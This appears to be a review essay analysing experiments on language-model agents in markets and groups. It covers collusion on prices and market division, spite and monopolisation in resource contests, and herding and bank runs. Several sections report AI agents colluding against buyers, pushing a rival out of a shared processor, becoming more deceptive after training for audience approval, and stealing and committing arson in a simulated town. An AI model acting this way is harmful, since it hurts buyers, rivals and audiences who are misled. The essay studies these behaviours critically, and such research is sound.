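The findings conflict more sharply when only one seller uses a language model. Keppo and colleagues recommend a variety of algorithms because their language model could not coordinate with a Q-learner. But Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round, the language model matched the program's price. Ties split the sales, so the program kept selling and raising its price, and both sellers reached the highest possible price in round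 21. A different algorithm therefore protects buyers only if it responds in ways that make high prices unprofitable or hard to maintain.

### Dividing the market

When firms choose quantities, they can also avoid competing by each specialising in a different product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studies this in a market with two firms and two products. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and tests remedies in the same kind of market. Each firm had a cost advantage in a different product, which it could make for 40 per unit, while the other product cost it 50. Over 50 rounds, without communicating, the language models moved towards specialisation in all ten reported runs with these unequal costs. In a typical split, the cheaper producer of a product made 80 units and the other firm made 5.

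Dividing the market this way did not necessarily hurt buyers, although it looks like a cartel agreement, because the models did not limit output enough to benefit from it. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total output. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, the lower-cost producer makes about 47 units and the other makes 27, for a price of 63.3. At the models' output of 80 and 5 units, the price is only 57.5, and each firm earns about 1,438 per round, compared with 1,444 in the equilibrium. In a real cartel, each firm would make 60 units of the product it makes more cheaply and none of the other, for a price of 70 and a profit of 1,800.

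Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nevertheless measured collusion by market structure. They scored each run from 0 to 4 according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the Nash level. They ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in pairs of the same model and of different models:

| Rules | Average score | Runs with the highest score |
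|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Prompt forbids collusion and market division | 3.02 | 44% |
| Outside program monitors and penalises firms | 1.82 | 6% |

Under the enforced rules, a program examined each round's quantities. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market. Firms that changed course could earn credits to reduce their fines. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. All six pairings scored lower than they did without rules. Pairs of different models scored about the same as identical pairs under every set of rules, as Lee's results on profits would suggest.

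The enforced rules clearly worked better than the prohibition, but the comparison favours them. The monitoring program looked for concentration and specialisation, which also determined the score. Firms therefore had a direct incentive to improve the score, and the experiment does not show that buyers paid less. The notices sent to firms also included advice on how to recover from a penalty, so the fines may not have caused the whole improvement.

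### Bans, damages and a new competitor

The three tests of changing the prompt gave different results. The prohibition made almost no difference overall in the quantity market, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. The results may differ because lowering a price is an obvious way to obey, whereas a firm in the quantity market must make more of the product on which it earns less. But 1.04 is almost at cost. Ordinary competition would not push the price that low, and no business would want software that did. When one seller could not see its rival's prices, the ban left an average price of 1.44, close to the competitive level.

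Garra found an effect between these extremes. Garra first repeated the comparison of the cautious and exploratory endings with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model than GPT-4. The cautious ending again led to higher prices, but only 76% of its runs finished above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the exploratory ending. Garra then tested three remedies in seven runs for each ending:

| Remedy | Average price, cautious ending | Average price, exploratory ending |
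|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and about 1.38 in the last, because adding another seller lowers the price the original two would charge without coordinating. The warning removed slightly more than half of the cautious sellers' excess over the competitive price. The damages removed most of that excess, although the sellers were never told about them and saw only lower profits. Each deduction from a seller's profit was its accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price. In the last 50 rounds, the deductions averaged less than 5% of the cautious sellers' profit.

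To calculate this penalty, a regulator would need to know the competitive price, and therefore costs and demand, which are hard to know outside a simulation. The original sellers didn't have to calculate anything like this when a third seller was added, but the experimenter drew the third seller's prices from around the old competitive price of 1.47, so this remedy also relied on knowing that price. The third seller both took customers and disrupted any pattern between the original two, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. With seven runs per group, the ranking of remedies is tentative, but penalties that changed what sellers earned did better than warnings in both Garra's experiment and the quantity market.

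### From four sellers to many

The evidence on larger markets is thin. Keppo and colleagues report that collusion failed to emerge with five sellers, whose price was only 3% above the competitive level. But they compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The demand formula gives a lower competitive price as sellers join, which changes the result:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Excess over it | Profit index at that price |
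|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers charged exactly what a single owner of all three products would have charged. The price given for five sellers is again the lowest one in the final round, so the average excess was probably greater than 15%. The five sellers did not agree on one price. The test for agreement also becomes stricter as the market grows, because every pair of prices must be within 5% of each other, and five sellers form ten pairs. Adding sellers lowered prices in this experiment but did not restore competition.

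In the single runs by Bichler and colleagues, prices did not fall steadily as the number of sellers rose. Three raw-record sellers averaged 0.26 at the end, while four stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. Three-seller markets that mixed raw-record and summary sellers ended close to the competitive price.

Extending the standard market from two sellers to 100 greatly increases the incentive to cut prices. When every seller charges what a single owner would, the best one-round price cut raises a seller's profit by about a fifth with two sellers and multiplies it by about 18 with 100. The single-owner price also rises, to 2.71, because in the formula each seller offers a new product that attracts more buyers. If new sellers offered the same product as existing ones, as they often do online, that price would not rise this way. The profit and price indexes would then not mean quite the same thing as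 in the experiments.

The mix of software that sellers use also matters. If ten sellers each picked one of Lee's four models at random, there would be a 94% chance that at least one used the model that kept prices moving. This might prevent a stable high price, though prices also drifted far above the single-owner level when every seller used that model. If most sellers bought the same software, the single-model results would be a better guide. A program might also summarize rivals' prices for each seller when there are too many rivals to list, which could make high prices harder to sustain even if the model stayed the same.

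In these experiments, demand usually stays fixed, costs never change and buyers cannot bring in new suppliers. A stable price is therefore easy to recognise, and a price cut cannot be a response to unsold stock. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high despite some random variation in demand and differences between sellers, so high prices do not require perfectly stable conditions. But their market had few sellers, and each could follow every rival's price.

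The experiments are most informative about markets where each seller has only a few close competitors, such as hotels in a small town, even if thousands of sellers use the same software nationally. They show that language models can quickly reach high prices in such markets without instructions to coordinate. They don't show whether a hundred sellers of the same item on one website would reach a high price, or whether that price would last once one seller cut it.

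## Experiments: language models in rivalry and scarcity

Language models that compete for a server, a customer or a vote can harm one another or the public. Purely selfish models might do this without envy, so the clearest sign of envy is still that a model accepts a loss to leave a rival worse off and gains nothing else.

### Paying for a lead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight language models a chance to do this. A model saw four options, each with points for itself and for another model, and picked one. It then learned that it was slightly or far ahead or behind, and could change its choice. Finally it learned which option the other model had supposedly picked, and could change again. Four status messages, four peer moves and 56 pairings of models made 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables. This is one of the tables, with the value of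 a point of lead, in own points, at which each option becomes the best choice:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Best if a point of lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | Less than 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 to 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 to 3 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | More than 3 |

A selfish model takes A. A model that moves to B gives up one point and improves its lead by five, which makes sense only if it values each point of lead at more than 0.2 of its own points. Envy in the narrow sense, a dislike of being behind, can explain choosing B but not C or D, because B already puts the model ahead. Choosing C or D requires a preference for being further ahead.

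Grok-3-mini mostly pursued its own points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their choices in response to the peer's moves. Llama 4 Maverick acted most strongly against the peer, moving to options that took points away from the peer even when it lost points too.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues' labels for these patterns are less reliable than the choices themselves. They call Mistral Small cooperative because it usually chose B and talked about fairness. But in the table they are discussing, A gives the model 5 points and its peer 7, while B gives them 4 and 2, so B is worse for both. They also list GPT-5-mini's choice of B as non-envious, although its explanation was that A would leave it behind its peer. By the test above, several models that they do not consider envious gave up a point to be ahead. The sacrifice was small, however,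 and the instructions presented the game as a scored evaluation, so a model might reasonably have assumed that rank mattered.

Their scores for how much a model cares about its lead have a similar problem. Choosing B scores 1 in one table and 0.8 in another, only because the second table offers larger leads elsewhere. Claude and DeepSeek kept choosing B, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret the two models' lower scores as reduced interest in relative gains.

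The paper's clearest example of spite is a conversation in which a Qwen model switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its peer, giving up four points. B would have given it the same lead while giving up only one, so a wish to be ahead can't explain why it chose C. Qwen may have been retaliating, or it may have miscalculated.

The experimenters scripted all of the peer's moves, including that one, so each conversation tested one model's reaction to a script, and two models never had the chance to provoke or appease each other. The scripts also included only one peer. In theory, the effect of envy in a large group depends on whether agents compare themselves with the average or with the leader, but with a single peer these are the same.

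The second half of the study used questionnaires that psychologists had written for people, about envy in general, at work and between siblings. When asked how much it bothered them that another model outperformed them, the models gave average ratings between 4.73 and 6.73 out of 7. Grok-3-mini was near the top, at 6.09 to 6.45, although it had mostly ignored its rival's points in the game. One item began "It eats me up inside when", and Grok replied in similar language. A model that was just matching the style of its prompt would do the same, so these ratings are poor evidence of how it would act when points are at stake.

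### Seven small models and one channel

The agents in Johnson's shared-channel experiment had no reason to care about one another's scores. Each ran a model with between 124 and 410 million parameters, which received only a string of digits: how many agents had tried to use the channel in each recent round. The program used the model's probabilities for the next digit to calculate the chance that demand would fit within capacity. Each agent also had a disposition p, and its chance of trying was

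p × forecast + (1 − p) × (1 − forecast)

When the forecast is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 tries 80% of the time and an agent with p = 0 tries 20% of the time.

Johnson compared five versions, for every capacity from one to six:

| Version | Models | Dispositions adapt | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; each agent tries with probability capacity / 7 | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
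| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When the channel had room for three agents or fewer, version 1 overloaded it least and version 2 most. With room for four or more, versions 4 and 5 did best and brought overloads close to zero. The ranking changed at a capacity of about half the population, and this change also appeared with 11 and 15 agents.

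Johnson explains the effect of groups by the variance of demand. A group of three that acts as one adds either three requests or none, so it contributes to the variance in proportion to 3². In version 5, the agents usually split into groups of three, three and one, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. A single herd of seven would give 49, and seven independent agents would give 7. Splitting a herd into smaller groups should make extreme demand rarer. With 15 agents, adding groups to version 4 lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten.

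But wide swings cause extra overloads only if average demand is at or below capacity. Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so if the models make similar forecasts, about half of the agents try in every round, whatever the forecast is. Average demand is then 3.5, which exceeds the channel's capacity of two, and wider swings would reduce overloads. For example, seven agents that all act on the same fair coin flip overload the channel half the time, while seven that each flip their own coin overload it 77% of the time.

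This suggests a simpler explanation for the crossover. The binomial formula gives these overload rates for version 1 and for seven agents that each toss a fair coin:

| Room for | Version 1 | Seven fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coins do not forecast, learn or form groups, yet they also do worse than version 1 at capacities up to three and better at four or more. Their 94% is close to the 91.5% that Johnson reports for version 5 at a capacity of one. Much of the crossover may therefore come from the agents' starting dispositions rather than their sophistication.

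Version 1 also had an advantage because Johnson set its rate using the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not have. Johnson advises a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations to give all the vehicles the same cheap software. On this evidence, that would work only if the software had both numbers.

The groups in version 5 are also an assumption, because Johnson wrote the rule that made agents join others with similar dispositions and leave groups that did badly. The experiment shows how such groups affect demand, but Johnson acknowledges that it doesn't show whether devices would form them on their own.

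Johnson's finding that some agents profit from the chaos looks weaker when they are compared with an agent that never tries to use the channel. When the channel had room for only one agent, those that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, mostly by holding back when it was overloaded, but an agent that never tried would have won about 92%. Holding back from an overloaded channel counts as a win even though the agent, such as a medical device, has not sent its data.

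### Larger models on the same problem

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with commercial models, in 43 runs with three or four agents each. With four agents and room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Agents deciding by fair coin flips would overload it in 31%. Mori and Johnson point out that model size may not explain the gap between the larger and smaller models, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how the program added randomness.

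The agents' personality, which a designer could change with a sentence in the prompt, affected how often they overloaded the system more than model size did. In groups of three larger models sharing a system with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents told to expect trends to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

Part of the overload arose because the prompt told agents to maximise their own payoff, which also rewarded staying away from an overloaded system. With three agents and room for one, agents earn the most if each tries 50% of the time, but this overloads the system half the time. A rate of one third would reduce this to 26%. But with four agents and room for two, 50% is the best rate for both goals, so the payoff rule does not explain the 72.5%.

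Mori and Johnson blame the agents' similar reasoning, which leads them to act at the same time. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times that of N independent agents. With ρ = 0.2, this factor is 1.6 for four agents and 20.8 for 100. For 100 agents that each try half the time, this correlation would raise the standard deviation of demand from 5 to 23. Similar reasoning would therefore be a much greater problem in large groups than in the small ones tested.

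The data suggest a different cause, at least in the groups that shared a personality. Those groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 out of 3 on the diversity measure, which implies typical correlations of about 0.06 to 0.14. The measure counts an agent that never changes its action as uncorrelated with the others, so it may understate how alike the agents were. In a system with room for one, three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time would cause an overload in 90% of rounds. The optimists may have asked too often, which would be easier to correct than similarity between agents.

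### Competing for computing time

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, described the rules of their scarcity experiments in enough detail to calculate what a selfish agent would do. In one experiment, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20 / total)².

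If all five agents request 4, each receives 4. If one asks for 8, it receives 5.6 and the others receive 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each receives 2, but an agent that went back to 4 would receive 1.2. Selfish agents would therefore all ask for 8 and together receive half of what the server can supply. In the experiment, losses were smaller when the prompt put avoiding overload first, or didn't rank it against the agent's own task, than when the prompt put the agent's own task first. None of the three prompts eliminated the losses.

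This temptation grows with the number of agents. With 100 agents and the same capacity per agent, one that doubled its request would receive 7.8 instead of 4, and the others would hardly be affected. If every agent did this, each would still end up with 2.

In another experiment, three agents, A, B and C, needed the same processor. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and there were only 20 cheap hours before the price rose too high for any agent to afford its second job. An agent that had just finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to move each other forward until they had used all 20 hours, and B could not finish.

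Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, and B lost by it. With turn-taking, all three agents would have finished their first jobs in a total of 18 cheap hours and earned $500 each, but none could then have afforded a second job. Under the alliance, B got no cheap hours and could not afford its first job. But A and C completed four jobs between them, compared with three under turn-taking, so the alliance was unfair to B but did not waste the processor.

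A also showed a possible sign of spite. In four of six trials it moved C ahead of B, and in some of these it wrote that the move would unsettle its competitors at no cost to itself. But when harm is free, even a very slight preference for it is enough to produce such a move. With a fee of $80 per move, A stopped moving C forward once its own work was done, which fits self-interest better than a wish to keep B out. The evidence is thin because there were only six trials in total and the model's explanation may not reflect why it chose as it did.

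In a third experiment, three agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project among themselves, and the project would fail unless someone took each step. When two of the steps offered little reward for the time they took, all three runs failed, although the prompt had warned the agents about this. Each agent waited for another to take those steps, and the project failed without a shared machine or a hostile move.

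### Training to win an audience

A program competing for attention can get ahead by misleading its audience, which harms the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for success encourages this. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

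The instructions told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks). These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
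| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, though mostly by small absolute amounts. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou highlight is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more deceptive pitch in every 310. They set it beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is more worrying.

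Winning and deceiving are also less closely linked than the name "Moloch's Bargain" suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no more often, and Llama's posts won more often but contained less disinformation. Some of the increase in deception may come from fine-tuning itself, since a model trained on its own drafts may drift from the source text whichever drafts the trainer keeps. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy on randomly chosen drafts.

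In a test of whether the gains carried over to people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. This makes the commercial incentive more credible, though participants may have liked the descriptions for their style rather than their false claims.

Envy played no part in this training, because the model competed only against its own second draft and was rewarded for being preferred. El and Zou tested only contests with two entries. With 50 entries, the winning message would probably be a more extreme example of whatever persuades readers, so training on winners could push the model further in that direction.

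### Ten agents for fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these experiments, put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones to talk, vote, transfer credits, steal, punch and set fire to buildings. The rules banned theft, violence and arson. An agent had to maintain its energy to survive, and the others could vote to remove it. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth mixed all four models.

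The survival figures below come from that paper. The crime counts cover thefts, punches and arson. Gemini's count comes from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, and the others come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the developer's own account.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
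| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

Akkil and colleagues ran every town several times and describe the general outcomes as consistent, but they give figures for only one run of each, so a reader cannot tell how much a count such as 352 would vary between runs. The differences between towns are still large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

How long a town lasted had little to do with its crime rate. The Grok town lasted about four days and the Gemini town all 15, yet both averaged about 46 crimes a day. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed anyone, but they died within a week because they neglected the actions they needed to survive.

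All five towns started with the same resources and rules, so scarcity alone cannot explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents committed none. Scarcity may still have contributed, but the researchers did not vary the starting resources or the number of agents between towns.

The mixed town shows that a model may behave differently among other models than among its own copies. According to Emergence AI, agents running Claude committed crimes there, although they had committed none in the Claude-only town. They may have been retaliating, copying others or protecting their supplies. The crime count later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten had died.

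The published logs could help researchers distinguish envy from these other motives. They record each agent's actions and credit transfers, so researchers could check whether agents mainly attacked those who were better off, and whether they did so even when there was nothing to steal.

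## Experiments: language models that see what others chose

Some agents in the mixed town may have turned to crime because they saw others do it, but copying is hard to isolate in a single run with so much happening. A cleaner method is to run the same group many times and vary whether its members can see one another's choices. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with people in their 2006 Music Lab study. Participants in an online market could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, some participants joined one of eight separate "worlds", each showing its own download counts, and others saw no counts.

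Hashemi and colleagues adapted this design for their song recommenders and ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight worlds with "weak influence", 720 agents saw the counts next to titles in random order. In eight more with "strong influence", the most recommended titles also came first. Every agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres, so that copies of one model would not all start from the same text.

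### How far the counts moved the choices

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares each song's share of recommendations in an influence world (p) with its share when agents chose alone (q):

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

D is 0 if all the shares match. A song that rises from 2% to 10% adds 0.10 × ln 5 = 0.16.

The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same rules. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.029 for the eight models that answered without reasoning first. At that level, about 70% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to different songs to match another world (0.029 × 48 songs ÷ 2). The same figure for two random halves of the agents that chose alone is only 7%.

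The counts changed the choices of all 13 models. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Since weak influence left the titles in random order, the counts alone caused herding. Sorting the list increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general index of capability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Under strong influence, models that did not reason diverged 3.2 times as much as those that did. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, was more than eight times the human figure.

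The ninefold gap probably overstates how much more the models copied. Even without counts, their recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were (Gini coefficients of 0.45 and 0.19). A song that agents almost never choose without counts adds a lot to D if an early accident makes it popular. A rise in share from 0.01% to 10% adds 0.69, more than four times as much as a rise from 2% to 10%. The gap is smaller for unpredictability, which is calculated without the independent shares. Models without reasoning were a little more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

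### Whether the herd corrects itself

Hashemi and colleagues tested whether later choices corrected early mistakes by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the songs' independent appeal. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later half matched that appeal better than the earlier half. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the model worlds, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

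They also compared two predictors of a song's success, its independent appeal and its share among the first 30 agents. These are the correlations for people and four of the models:

| | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
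| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A high figure for the first 30 agents does not by itself show copying. GPT-5 scores high on both predictors, perhaps because its first 30 agents liked the same songs as the rest. Gemma is the clear case of a runaway cascade, because its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly and that ranking depended little on the songs themselves.

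The comparison with people is loose. The models read lyrics and recommended songs, whereas people listened and downloaded. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and the models saw a list. Each population was also made up of copies of one model, and the agents had nothing to gain from an accurate recommendation. The narrow choice of four songs added to the herding, since average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75 when agents could read the lyrics of 12. The worlds ended after 720 agents, so a correction might still have come later.

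### Agents with evidence of their own

The song recommenders had only titles, genre preferences and the counts when they chose what to read. By contrast, Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, gave models private information of known quality and found less herding than among people.

Hansen and Lee used a trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run in London with 32 finance professionals and published in 2009. They replaced the professionals with two Claude models, Llama 3 70B, and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the game, eight traders take turns buying an asset, selling it or doing nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time.

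The game has three versions. In the first, the price fully reflects the information in each trade, so one purchase raises it from 50 to 70. In the second, the price-setter believes that most traders know nothing, and the same purchase raises it only to 54. In the third, the price stays at 50.

| | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on white and sell on blue, price moves fully | 46% | 61% |
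| Buy on white and sell on blue, price moves slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Buy on white and sell on blue, price fixed | No figure | Over 99% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price moves fully | 19% | 9% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price moves slowly | 12% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee call it rational to follow the signal, but this is not always the most profitable choice. The fixed-price version is the sequential cascade model, so a trader with a blue signal should still buy after two purchases. The asset is then worth 70 on average and costs 50, but the models sold it.

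The models' explanations suggest that they used a shortcut. In nearly two thirds of them, the models valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, ignoring what the earlier trades revealed. This shortcut accounts for most of the pattern in the table. While the price stays near 50, it lies between the two values, so the models follow their signals. If the price rises above 70 or falls below 30, the shortcut can make them trade against the crowd. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales and one purchase, and an agent with a blue signal bought because it valued the asset at 30. In the first version, every trade in which a model ignored its signal went against the crowd in this way.

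When Hansen and Lee told the models each time herding was the best choice, average earnings in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The shortcut had therefore cost individual traders much of what they could have earned, although it kept private signals visible to the group.

Both results can be true because the tasks gave agents different things to rely on. The traders had a signal with a stated accuracy and a price that made popular choices more expensive. The song recommenders had no such price and didn't know how reliable their own taste was. The signal seems to matter more than the price, since the models did not herd even when the price was fixed. The form of the question may also have discouraged herding. Hansen and Lee asked each agent what it would do after a white signal and what it would do after a blue one, which draws attention to the signal. The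 professionals answered the same question, so its form cannot explain why they herded more than the models. Giving song recommenders a private rating of known accuracy could test whether the signal explains the difference between the tasks.

Whether the models followed a signal also depended on its label. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, and Llama often made the same trade regardless of its signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model with reasoning switched on, behaved much as before.

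### When matching the others pays

Neither the song recommenders nor the traders gained anything simply by agreeing with others. Investors in a fund can, because withdrawals force it to sell assets at a loss and leave less for those who stay. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, modelled a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to decide at the same time whether to redeem their shares. An investor who redeems gets 1. An investor who stays gets

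2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number who redeem. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are therefore Nash equilibria, and the same is true for any θ between 0.50 and about 0.76.

Investors cannot see one another's choices before they decide. Q-learners receive rewards that depend on the others' choices, and after training they all redeemed below θ = 0.56 and all stayed above it. Thirty copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1 split in the middle range of θ despite identical prompts. Some expected the others to reach the better outcome and stayed, while others assumed the worst or had no clear expectation and redeemed.

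These agents were easier to predict when each copy received its own private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ. All of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and the number of redemptions closely matched the theory. The Q-learners became more inclined to redeem as the readings became less accurate.

Adding risk widened the difference between the two kinds of agent. Anand and colleagues changed the game so that the investments succeeded with probability θ and otherwise left nothing, without changing the average return. The language models behaved as before, but the Q-learners came to redeem at almost every θ. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so that a Q-learner correctly values staying at 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure lowers this estimate by 10%, and five in a row bring it down to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, so the learner now rarely stays and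 has little chance to correct the estimate. Similarly outdated estimates lead coupled sellers to keep prices high, but here the error costs the learners money.

The formula also implies that a run can be an equilibrium over a wider range of θ when more investors are able to redeem. If only ten of the 50 could redeem, the range would be 0.50 to 0.53. If 40 could, it would include every θ above 0.50. In the experiment, the number able to redeem was always 30.

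*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) rewarded agents for making the same choice, in a setting where agreement harms nobody. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw the results of its own last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the group nevertheless came to use a single letter. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, after about as many encounters per agent.

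Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference at the start. In a version with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 56.3% of the time in their third. The difference came from how they responded to failing to match. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent picked M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents with a few histories would reveal this bias, which their first choices alone don't show.

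### Predicting a group from one agent

If experimenters know how one agent responds to every situation it could meet, they can calculate what a whole group will do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tried this on networks of 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had already shared the post. The agent then decided whether to share it, and decided again whenever that number rose.

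Baumann and Starnini first measured how a single agent responds. For each post, they varied the number of contacts up to 155 and the number of those contacts who had shared it, and asked the model 200 times about every combination, about two million queries per post. The proportion of sharers was not enough to predict the answer. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

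Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them to share first, but a smaller proportion, whereas agents in threshold models need a fixed proportion. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had, or about 30%. With 152 contacts, it took between 12 and 18, or about 10%. Having many contacts therefore protects an agent less than a fixed-proportion rule would suggest.

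Repeated exposure adds to the effect. If f(m, k) is the chance that an agent with k contacts shares when m of them have, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, five exposures with a 10% chance each give a total of 41%.

When Baumann and Starnini replaced the language models with random draws from the measured responses, they got cascades of nearly the same size that took off at nearly the same point. They say they expected this, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The failure of a simpler prediction is more informative. When they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, they predicted that almost any seed would set off a large cascade in networks with a few very well-connected agents. With the full responses, a large cascade required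 a seed of between 4% and 13% of the agents.

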